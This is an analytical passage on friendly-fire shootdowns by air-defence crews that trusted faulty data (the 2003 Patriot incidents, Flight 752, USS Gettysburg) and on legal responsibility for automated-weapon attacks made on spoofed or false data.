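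Near the village, automatic stopping offers the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, provided that an alert only pauses the attack. If the operator then reacts too slowly, the target escapes, but the weapon does not hit a house. The operator is still needed to catch false data that pass every automatic check.

A missile defence system with six seconds to respond can't wait or circle, and an extra operator would not have time to check anything. So the crew have to do most of the checking before the raid, when they set the limits of the automatic mode.

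## Shootdowns by crews who trusted faulty data

In 2003, 2020 and 2024, air-defence crews destroyed friendly or civilian aircraft because they believed that missiles were coming. Across these cases, software mislabelled an aircraft, interference created a false missile track, a crew failed to align its radar, and a ship's IFF kept breaking down. No investigation has established that an enemy spoofed the data in any of them, but they are relevant because a false track can look the same on the screen whether an enemy or a fault produced it. The crews also thought that people might die if they waited, a pressure that no simulator can reproduce.

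### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot system also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch instead of vetoing it. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, which it shares with friendly aircraft. The army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

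On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The first landed safely. A Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and shot it down, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, summarises the American and British inquiries. The American board concluded that the battery had fired in self-defence and that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. The British board also criticised Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training.

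*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, found that operational tests had already shown the army that Patriot could misclassify tracks. The developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the army had not accounted for it in the crews' training or procedures. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could.

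The best evidence against the label was that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area. When a threat is rare, most labels for it can be wrong even if the software seldom makes mistakes, as with alerts on a quiet front. If the software gave this label to one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and one track in 100,000 was actually an anti-radiation missile, the label would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

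According to Shukla, a deliberate pause could have given the software time to correct its classification, or the crew time to compare the track with other information. But the crew had less than ten seconds to think of pausing, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. A pause would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real. A commander could have dealt with the problem more safely beforehand by requiring stronger evidence to classify a track as this kind of missile in an area where nobody expected one.

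The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent another mistake. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The track was later found to be the result of radar interference.

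According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode with a target already selected, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

In standby, a person controlled the launch, but the order to get ready returned that control to the software and restored the weapon's permission to fire without a recovery rule. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An on-screen message such as "ready = fire" might have prevented the launch, even if nobody had recognised the track as false.

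Hawley's 2007 report describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, which suggests a wrong label on a real aircraft. In his later, fuller account, the software had labelled an object that wasn't there, so an operator who asked only whether the track was a missile or an aircraft would have been wrong either way. A second radar elsewhere would have been a better check, because it probably wouldn't have shown the same false track.

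An army board later found that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18. He does not say how much time the director had.

### Hawley's account of trust and training

American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful attacks on ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The chance that Patriot would attack a passing aircraft was far lower, so a crew could watch the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and reasonably conclude that it was reliable.

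Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions the army had made over many years. He describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Instructors concentrated on drills that crews could complete correctly without much thought, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla said of the training, "all it trains you to do is just react".

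As engineers automated more of the system, the operators also went from controlling each step to supervising and waiting for something to go wrong. A general described the job in an email as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of work. He also thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the operator cannot exercise the control they formally have.

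Hawley had warned the army about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. But the army's own board also criticised the "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for more human control and for training with unexpected situations. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur, not when or how often.

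The nine successful engagements are a reason not to overcorrect by distrusting the system too much. Hawley supports automatic fire against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, when operators who trust the system too little could prevent it from defending anyone. He objects that Patriot's automatic mode was almost all or nothing. It gave operators few ways to influence a particular decision, for example by questioning one label while the software kept defending against other tracks.

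### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. The crew was using a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system. According to the final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, the crew had failed to realign the system's radar with north after moving it, so the directions it showed were wrong by about 107 degrees.

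The airliner had just taken off from Imam Khomeini airport and was climbing towards the north-west. The misaligned radar made it appear to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

This error would have been hard for software to detect from the radar data alone. A misalignment rotates the whole radar picture around the launcher but leaves distances, speeds and heights unchanged, and the tracks remain smooth. Yet an aircraft 10 kilometres from the launcher would appear about 16 kilometres from its real position. As with the false shift of a whole drone swarm, only an outside reference can reveal the error.

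For the Tor crew, that could have been any object in a known direction. An airliner leaving Imam Khomeini airport would have appeared to take off from a place without a runway. Comparing the radar with a correctly aligned one would also have exposed the error. Nobody seems to have known that the radar was misaligned, but the crew knew they had moved it, which was reason enough to check.

Other evidence did not depend on the compass direction. The aircraft was climbing, which fits a departing airliner better than a missile approaching its target. It was also broadcasting its identity to civilian receivers, and controllers had obtained military approval before it left. An operator could use that information only if it was available at the console.

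The first missile hit the airliner less than three minutes after takeoff. The operator could not reach his superiors, and under the procedure described in the Iranian report, he was not allowed to fire without their reply. He fired anyway, and launched a second missile about 30 seconds later when the target stayed on course.

The rule against firing without approval was a stop condition that did not depend on the radar. If the operator had followed it, the misalignment would have been harmless that morning. He may have believed that following it would let a missile reach Tehran, and such a rule is hardest to obey when the operator believes this.

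The evidence is weaker than in the American cases because Iran was investigating its own armed forces. A Canadian government team published an analysis in June 2021, without access to the witnesses or the physical evidence. It found no sign that the attack was premeditated but considered Iran's explanation incomplete. The misalignment explains why the aircraft seemed to come from the wrong direction, but not why the operator concluded that an object coming from that direction was a missile.

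### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for a group of American warships in the Red Sea led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Just before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December, after hours of Houthi missile and drone attacks from Yemen, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18F Super Hornet fighters. The first missile destroyed one aircraft, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other.

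A year later, the Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its description of the IFF faults. The display sometimes showed old IFF data. At other times it omitted replies from Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF, or failed to match IFF data with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. An operator who had just seen IFF work could easily assume it was still working a few minutes later.

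According to Shukla, the log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours there were five more failures and resets, about twice the average rate. The ship's crew did not report them to their superiors, although the strike group's orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF.

Link 16, the data link aircraft and ships use to share their positions, also failed at about six that evening and came back just after nine, according to Marine Corps Times. Later, as the jets returned, the cruiser reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the radar on an E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead, also malfunctioned.

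Someone on the Gettysburg had reset the IFF system and so knew about its failures. But the watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, was changing as the jets came back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF had failed. Fatigue was another problem. WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025) reports that some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

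The two jets appeared as "unknown", not as enemy missiles. An operator who knows that IFF is broken should interpret that label very differently from one who thinks it works. Suppose a track is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile before anyone checks IFF, and working equipment receives a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft. If the equipment works, a track that doesn't reply is ten times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. If the equipment is out of order half the time, that track is still about five times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile.

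The crew also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two defensive patrols, the refuelling aircraft and the E-2D were still in the air. The Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning that night's strikes and, by Shukla's account, had only a couple of slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defensive patrols. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days.

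There was good evidence that the tracks were aircraft. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, which a missile would not do. A call to the carrier could have established that two jets were about to land, and the helicopter might also have helped. If IFF showed no reply from an aircraft the crew knew was friendly, the equipment was probably at fault.

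In Shukla's timeline, the Gettysburg detected the tracks at 23:23 and announced the attack at 23:24. According to Marine Corps Times, the two launches came between 23:25 and 23:26. The crew therefore had about one or two minutes before the first launch. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators as saying that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

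Accounts differ on the time between the two missile launches. WVTF gives 92 seconds, while Shukla gives about 40. In 92 seconds, an operator could have noticed the error unaided and checked it, which took 79 seconds in the time budget for the munition. Forty seconds would probably have been enough only if somebody had already raised the alarm.

Several people raised the alarm. The strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on a track that the Gettysburg had identified as a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes after the first report of an attack, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the action for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire. Other calls to stop went unheard or had no effect. The Gettysburg had already selected a third friendly aircraft as a target when someone on board shouted "abort".

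The strike group's officers had a role much like that of an operator "on the loop". Under a system called command by negation, the Gettysburg could act on its own judgment unless a superior countermanded it. This saves time when communications and sensors work well. That night, a lack of objection counted as permission, even though the people who could have objected were using some of the same unreliable systems.

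The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article lists the malfunctions. The passages of the investigation quoted by The War Zone are more convincing because they include the faults in IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made the decision to fire wrong. A crew that knew about the faults could have allowed for them, so either better equipment or a better handover might have prevented the shootdown.

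### Comparing the cases

| | Tornado | F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Aircraft labelled as a missile, no usable IFF reply | Track of a missile that did not exist | Radar misaligned by about 107 degrees | IFF failing intermittently, jets shown as "unknown" |
| Who knew of the fault | Testers knew of similar errors | Apparently nobody at the time | Apparently nobody | Some of the ship's crew, but not the new watch |
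| Evidence against firing | No such missiles expected there | Disputed | Climbing aircraft, approved flight | Slow descent, contact with the carrier |
| Time before launch | Less than 10 seconds | Probably very short | About 10 seconds to interpret the data | About 1–2 minutes |
| What could have exposed the error | Wider air picture | Another radar | Any object in a known direction | Call to the carrier, IFF test on a known aircraft |

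The crews in these cases all fired. Nobody has compiled a similar record of times when a crew distrusted its data and waited, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often operators correctly decide whether to fire. They are better evidence of what prevents people from using the available information.

Lack of time only partly explains these shootdowns. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had several times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, and better evidence against firing. Like the crew of the *Vincennes*, they did not use the extra time to test their first impression. More time helps only if somebody asks a question that could prove the impression wrong, such as "How many of our aircraft are still out?"

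Distrust of automation would also have helped in only some of the cases. The Patriot crews accepted the software's labels. On the Gettysburg, people rather than software identified the jets as missiles, partly because they had been under attack for hours and partly because they trusted equipment that had stopped working. In Tehran, the radar gave a false direction, but by Iran's account the operator judged the target to be a threat. Teaching crews to question labels would not be enough if they still accepted a reported position or the absence of a reply without question.

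In two of the cases, information about unreliable equipment existed but did not reach the people who needed it most. A status line on the Gettysburg's displays could have shown how long ago IFF last identified an aircraft correctly and how often it had failed that day. Patriot training could easily have included a warning that tests had produced false missile labels. Neither measure requires a new sensor. They would not have helped the Tor crew, who needed a compulsory alignment check after every move.

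Two of the crews also fired again before finding out what they had hit. The interval was about 30 seconds in Tehran and between 40 and 92 seconds in the Red Sea. A rule requiring a fresh identification before each launch could prevent a second mistake, but it might be fatal in a real attack by several missiles. It would be easier to justify for slow tracks near a friendly airfield or carrier, where aircraft are common and the crew may have a few seconds to check.

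In 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Laird writes in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* that the operators mistook the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture, and that all six crew members survived. The article is an opinion piece rather than an investigation, and no published findings seem to establish whether faulty data caused those losses or the friendly-fire incident near the Strait of Hormuz the same year.

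### Repairs and new training

After 2003, the army changed Patriot's software and how crews supervised the system. It tested a coordination centre at battalion level to give more people a wider view of the air battle before a launch. An official view at the time was that two people in a van could no longer do the job alone. Tests had to show that the centre made decisions more accurate without making them too slow.

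From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a unit trained for the test of the new software. It completed the planned exercises, but Hawley found that individuals and crews were not performing to the required standard. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common, as were lost tracks and network failures like those of 2003. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for.

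That test used a poorly prepared unit and an unfinished reform, so it can't show how well the finished version works. By 2017, Hawley saw some improvement. The army had accepted that the system could be wrong, had added more oversight of decisions to fire, and was teaching crews how to question a label. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when something happened that the crew had not practised.

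The Navy cut back flight operations and tightened its air-defence procedures immediately after the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Shukla. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that connects the ships' radars, displays and weapons, and had started 15 training initiatives.

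These figures measure effort, and there is little public evidence yet of what it has achieved. In its report for the 2025 financial year, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) still had concerns about the reliability and software stability of the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. The Navy expected to complete further tests of the relevant versions in the 2027 financial year.

Better software would reduce the number of failures, but the next watch would still need to know about those that remained. Shukla recommends tighter control from above, instead of command by negation, whenever IFF or data links are unreliable. On the Gettysburg, that could have meant asking the carrier before firing at an unknown track. The same rule would have been impractical for a Patriot crew with a ballistic missile seconds away. Such a crew can more usefully reduce the weapon's permissions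 when the fault appears, before there is a track on the screen.

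## Who answers for an attack made on false data

Suppose the munition over the wood accepts a spoofed position, wrongly identifies a farm lorry in the village as the radar, and kills four people. The commander approved an attack on a radar, the operator did not intend to hit a lorry, and an enemy transmitter supplied the false position. This raises five questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

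| Question | Who may have to answer | What someone must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | The operator, or anyone else in the unit | A broken order, procedure or professional standard | Reprimand, loss of post, sometimes a military trial |
| Criminal guilt | The person who made the decision | A crime and a guilty state of mind | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
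| State responsibility | The country whose forces attacked | A breach of that country's international obligations | Compensation, apology |
| Design and testing | Manufacturers, engineers, testers | Careless work or withheld test results | Dismissal, contract penalties, lawsuits |

An operator may deserve a reprimand without having committed a crime, and a state may owe compensation even if none of its soldiers is guilty of anything.

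### What a prosecutor must prove

To convict someone of a war crime for killing civilians in an attack, the prosecutor must prove what the accused knew and wanted, as well as the killing itself. An operator who recognises the farm lorry and attacks it anyway acts with intent. One who realises the position may be wrong, knows there are houses nearby and attacks without a good reason for taking the risk is reckless. One who overlooks a warning that a careful operator would have seen is negligent. An operator who sincerely believes the lorry is a radar has made an honest mistake, which may be reasonable or careless.

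Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that word as covering recklessness but not negligence. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness as well as negligence. National law can go further. American military law, for example, punishes soldiers who neglect their duties, whether or not anyone dies.

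An operator who fails to notice a false feed believes the munition is where the map shows it, and so usually lacks the knowledge that a war crime requires. The failure may still breach the duty to verify the target under Article 57, but that breach is not a crime by itself. Before the International Criminal Court, the operator's belief has to be sincere but doesn't have to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to accept that anyone held a belief the more absurd it is. A prosecutor would therefore look for evidence that the operator had seen the danger, such as a remark on the recording or a question to a colleague.

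An operator's failure to recognise a real attack is weak evidence even of negligence. In the experiment with simulated drones, participants dismissed some real attacks although they had genuine video and were trying to judge correctly.

Sometimes nobody is at fault for an attack made on false data. In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, West (2024) concludes that neither a hardware malfunction nor an unforeseeable software error is a war crime without human fault. West thinks fears of an "accountability gap" are overblown, because the same is true of ordinary weapons. West is right about the law, but this doesn't fully answer the worry, because West also accepts that weapons using AI carry a greater risk of software errors. If these weapons take over more decisions, there may be more deaths for which no individual is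 guilty.

### The same attack in three versions

If the spoofing was slow, every check passed and cloud hid the river, the operator had no visible sign of a problem, and has broken no procedure and committed no crime. The commander may still have to explain why they chose a munition with no independent way to find its position for an attack beside a village where spoofing was likely. If the commander considered the risk and had reason to think the camera would be enough, that decision is hard to call reckless.

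**An ambiguous alert.** An alert showed that the satellite and camera positions differed by 600 metres, and the operator let the attack continue without looking at the raw video. If the unit's procedures required that check, the operator broke them and can expect discipline. Criminal guilt depends on what the operator thought the alert meant. On the quiet front in the earlier example, most alerts were false, and an operator who had already seen several that day might honestly have dismissed another. An operator near the active spoofer who knew that most alerts there were correct, knew about the houses, and went ahead because the radar might escape would look reckless.

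The message on the screen would look the same however reliable the alert was. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would therefore need to show that somebody had told the operator how reliable the alerts were. If a military never measures that reliability, it is harder to convict its operators and harder to train them.

Suppose a technician finds that a munition's receiver keeps false data after spoofing and logs the fault, but nobody tells the operator. The operator is the least blameworthy person involved. If the technician or a shift leader forgets to pass on the warning, that is negligence and a matter for discipline. An officer who reads the log, is aware that the munition will fly beside a village and orders the launch anyway knowingly takes a risk. If the officer hides the fault so that the operator won't object, the operator is little more than the officer's instrument.

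More often, the knowledge is probably divided. The technician knows about the fault and the commander knows about the village, but neither has the combined knowledge that would make the decision reckless. There may then be no one to convict, even though the armed force as a whole had all the information it needed.

### The commander and the state

Under the customary rule of command responsibility that West quotes, commanders are guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. An operator who made an honest mistake has committed no war crime, so the commander isn't guilty under this rule. The commander can't be guilty of a war crime by the munition either, because only people can commit crimes.

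The commander's own decisions matter more. West proposes asking whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon works, authorised a use consistent with its purpose and the law of war, and responded properly if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. West considers the commander liable if the answer to any of these questions is no and a war crime follows. This seems too broad as a rule of criminal law, since a commander who misunderstood the weapon may only have been negligent, but it is a sensible professional standard.

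Armed forces also hold commanders professionally responsible for everything in their unit, including training and equipment. A navy can therefore remove a captain whose crew was badly prepared without accusing the captain of a crime.

A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when a soldier disobeys orders or no individual is found guilty. If one part of the force knew about the fault in the receiver, the state would find it hard to rely on the operator's ignorance as a defence.

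Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. Some scholars have proposed strict liability for serious violations, under which having taken care would be no defence, but states have not adopted it. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible when its forces fire in the mistaken belief that they are under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree.

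If reasonable care is the test, a court would examine how the state trained and tested the weapon, how well it protected the weapon from interference, and whether it stopped using the weapon after the first error. The state might also plead *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. But that defence fails if the state accepted the risk, and any country that launches a satellite-guided weapon over Ukraine in 2026 knows that spoofing is likely.

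### Designers and testers

The most important mistake may have been made years before the attack. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) examine what the law requires before, during and after the deployment of AI weapons. They conclude that a state could violate the law of war by using a completely opaque model, whose behaviour nobody can foresee or explain. They also warn against examining only the software that selects targets. Navigation software can also determine what the weapon attacks, as when a false position brings a farm lorry into the munition's view, and navigation and target selection may use the same perception system.

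These duties fall mainly on the state. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether the law would prohibit a new weapon, but it does not make it a war crime for an engineer to test the weapon badly. The engineer usually does not know where a commander will use the weapon, and so is even less likely than the operator to intend a particular attack. West replies that militaries already have ways to hold manufacturers, programmers, testers and maintenance staff accountable if an investigation finds them negligent or reckless.

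Victims have fewer ways to hold anyone responsible. Relatives of some of those killed by the *Vincennes* sued the United States and companies involved in building its Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that the government is immune from claims that arise from combat and that the companies could not be sued either. A manufacturer with little to fear from lawsuits will be careful mainly if its military customer insists on it.

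Testers who find a fault have a more specific duty to make sure the weapon's users hear about it. The Patriot's testers had found that it gave false labels, so the failure occurred somewhere in passing that finding on to the crews.

### Can responsibility pass to the enemy?

Another possibility is that the enemy who spoofed the munition should answer for the deaths. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that the enemy can be responsible if it could foresee the harm. By causing an AI weapon to strike something, it then becomes an attacker itself. It must verify what the weapon will hit, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions, such as triggering the deception only when few people are nearby.

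Kwik builds on the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, responsibility passes to someone who interferes with a weapon to direct it at a chosen target, or who intends it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If the person only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the attacker's duties stay with the weapon's user. Kwik would transfer them to the person interfering in that case too. The user often can't detect the deception in time, so the deceiver may be the only person able to protect the civilians.

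| What the enemy does | What the enemy can foresee | Who has the attacker's duties, in Kwik's view |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a soldier from the recognition model | Less violence | Usually the weapon's user |
| Makes the weapon waste shots on whatever is nearby | Civilian deaths, if civilians are there | The enemy |
| Makes villagers' bags look like rifles so that the weapon shoots them | Civilian deaths, which are the purpose | The enemy, who may be guilty of a war crime |
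| Corrupts training data long before the weapon is used | Too little to weigh the harm | Usually the weapon's user |

Camouflage is the easy case for this theory. A soldier whose uniform makes a drone ignore him has made the drone less dangerous, and has made no attack that would require precautions. The drone may keep searching and hit a farm lorry instead, but the soldier can hardly foresee this, because it depends on the drone's software, its user's instructions and who happens to drive past.

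The case is harder if the pattern makes the model label the soldier "civilian". Killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian is perfidy, which the law forbids. In Kwik's view, a machine cannot be deceived in the legal sense, because it only executes its program. But if an operator sees the label and calls off the attack, a person has been deceived. The same uniform could therefore be lawful against an autonomous drone but unlawful against a supervised one if its wearer then opens fire. This is odd, because the wearer usually can't know which kind of drone is overhead.

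The theory is designed for deception that sends fire towards civilians. In a case like Kwik's market example, where an automatic gun shoots the shoppers, few people would want the gun's owner to carry all the blame. Kwik would still require the owner to keep monitoring the weapon, make it resistant to foreseeable tricks and intervene when civilians are in danger. An operator who sees the shoppers must stop the gun, whoever caused the error.

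Kwik's article deals with deceptive patterns and corrupted training data, but the same test could apply to the spoofed munition. The harm is foreseeable if the enemy knows that a false position will bring the munition over the village, but much less foreseeable if the enemy broadcasts one false signal over a whole region without knowing which weapons will receive it.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal service, sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to cause harm (*When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, Lieber Institute, August 2026). He finds it difficult to call it an attack if the state deflects the weapon without directing it at anything else. In that case, the state that fired the weapon would remain responsible for the violence. Boothby calls these thoughts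 preliminary and expects many cases between these two to be difficult. He also leaves open who the criminal would be if one side's AI chose the target and the other side's automatic defence then diverted the weapon into civilians.

Kyiv is a good test of the disagreement. Ukrainian jammers cut off Russian drones' guidance over the city, and some of the drones will foreseeably hit houses. Read broadly, Kwik's test might give the defenders an attacker's duties towards their own population. Kwik avoids part of this problem by treating a general loss of accuracy case by case, and by leaving responsibility with the weapon's user if the consequences are very uncertain. Boothby's distinction gives a clearer answer, since Russia fired the drones and Ukraine did not choose what they hit. Ukraine would still have to take feasible precautions to protect its civilians, such as sounding alarms and providing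 shelters, but it would not have to justify each deflected drone as if Ukraine had launched it.

Foreseeability is still the better test for a deceiver who knows that a particular weapon will turn towards a particular village. Otherwise the deceiver could escape responsibility by not caring where the weapon goes.

Any of this would be difficult to prove afterwards. Kwik acknowledges that the enemy's state of mind is hard to establish, and that the weapon's owner is probably the only party able to examine what went wrong. The owner also has an interest in blaming the enemy. Unless the weapon records its raw sensor data as well as its conclusions, a military could attribute almost any bad attack to spoofing. Kwik intends the test mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know beforehand who has the duty to protect civilians.

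### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person within the attacking force. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

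An operator with a stop button is an obvious person to hold responsible. After the attack on the village, investigators would find that the link worked, the log contained an alert and nobody pressed the button. They could easily conclude that the operator failed. They would have to look harder to discover that the same alert had been false 20 times that week, or that the operator had nine other munitions to watch.

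Supervision can make the problem worse. A manufacturer may add an operator to reassure the public, and a military may accept weak integrity checks because someone is watching. Both then make the operator responsible without providing the means to fulfil that responsibility.

Under this argument, people who know about a fault and accept it are still responsible for that choice. That includes an operator who learns that the camera check has failed, could safely report it and launches anyway, and a commander who sends out the munition without waiting for a repair. West argues more generally that commanders keep their duties however remote they are from the weapon that attacks. Before relying on such a weapon, they need to know, among other things, how well it distinguishes lawful targets and how recent its data are.

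How far a person can be said to have accepted a fault depends on what they could have done about it. A junior operator who reported a broken check three times and was ordered to continue has much more excuse than a commander who could have postponed the attack. Investigators therefore need to ask who knew about the fault and who had the power to repair it, allow for it or ground the weapon.

### What happened after the shootdowns

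The inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns mostly looked for causes. In the Tornado case, the American finding that the battery's crew had acted in self-defence left little basis for charging them, and the British inquiry criticised the system, the rules and the training. In the F/A-18 case, the army board came closer to blaming one person, because it thought the tactical director could have aborted the interceptor. No court-martial seems to have followed either shootdown.

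The *Gettysburg* investigation was more direct about the captain. According to The War Zone, it held him responsible and found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, calling the decision "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The investigators did not accept the faulty equipment as an excuse, because they thought he could have understood and mitigated both the faults and the crew's lack of skill.

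That is close to the principle that a commander who accepts a known fault must answer for it. But the investigators wrote that some decisions that constrained the captain were beyond his control, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) likewise describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The captain did not cause the shortage of supply ships that cut short the strike group's training.

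A little more than a month after the shootdown, another officer relieved him of command. Navies use "relieved" for routine handovers as well as dismissals, and The War Zone does not describe the change as a punishment. The Navy removed the names of those responsible and any punishments from the published investigation. A senior officer told reporters that there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved, but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. The secrecy protects sailors from public anger, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the people who supplied the faulty software, shortened the training or failed to pass on the warnings faced consequences too.

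Iran prosecuted ten members of its armed forces over Flight 752. On 16 April 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the commander of the Tor-M1 to 13 years in prison, ten of them enforceable, and the other nine to one to three years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran court issues sentences downing Ukraine flight PS752* (2023). Aviacionline's *Iranian tribunal releases final ruling on Ukraine Boeing 737-800 missile strike case* describes the ruling as final.

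Firstpost's *Iran's judiciary announces jail terms for those behind downing of Ukraine flight* (2023) reports that the main defendant received ten years for failing to heed orders and three for being an accessory to "semi-intentional murder". Aviación al Día's *Iran sentences 10 military personnel for downing Ukraine Airlines plane in 2020* (2023) adds that he will serve only the longer term. *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison In 2020 Downing* reports that the court accepted he had wrongly believed the target was hostile. The court still convicted him over the deaths of 176 people, but his sentence for disobedience was more than three times as long.

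His superiors received shorter sentences. In the list published in Babel's *Ukrainian ambassador*, the then commander of Tehran's regional operations centre received up to 18 months, and the then commanders of Tehran's air-defence zone and of air defence for the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force received one year each. This resembles a moral crumple zone, because the operator received the heaviest punishment. By Iran's account, though, he broke the one rule that would have prevented the shootdown, so he had more control than Elish's typical operator. Whether his superiors deserved longer sentences depends on evidence that Iran has not released. Human Rights Watch criticised the trial's lack of transparency, and the four countries pursuing Iran over the shootdown said the trial brought the families neither truth nor justice.

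The Navy published a detailed account of the causes but withheld the punishments, while the Iranian judiciary announced the punishments without releasing most of the evidence. In neither case can the public judge whether the blame matched each person's control over what happened.

Iran's responsibility as a state is still in dispute. In its appeal to the International Court of Justice (*Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2025), Iran describes the shootdown as an unintentional error by forces that fired without authorisation, and denies breaching the aviation treaties. The lack of authorisation helps explain the commander's sentence, but his act is still attributable to the state because he was acting as a member of its armed forces.

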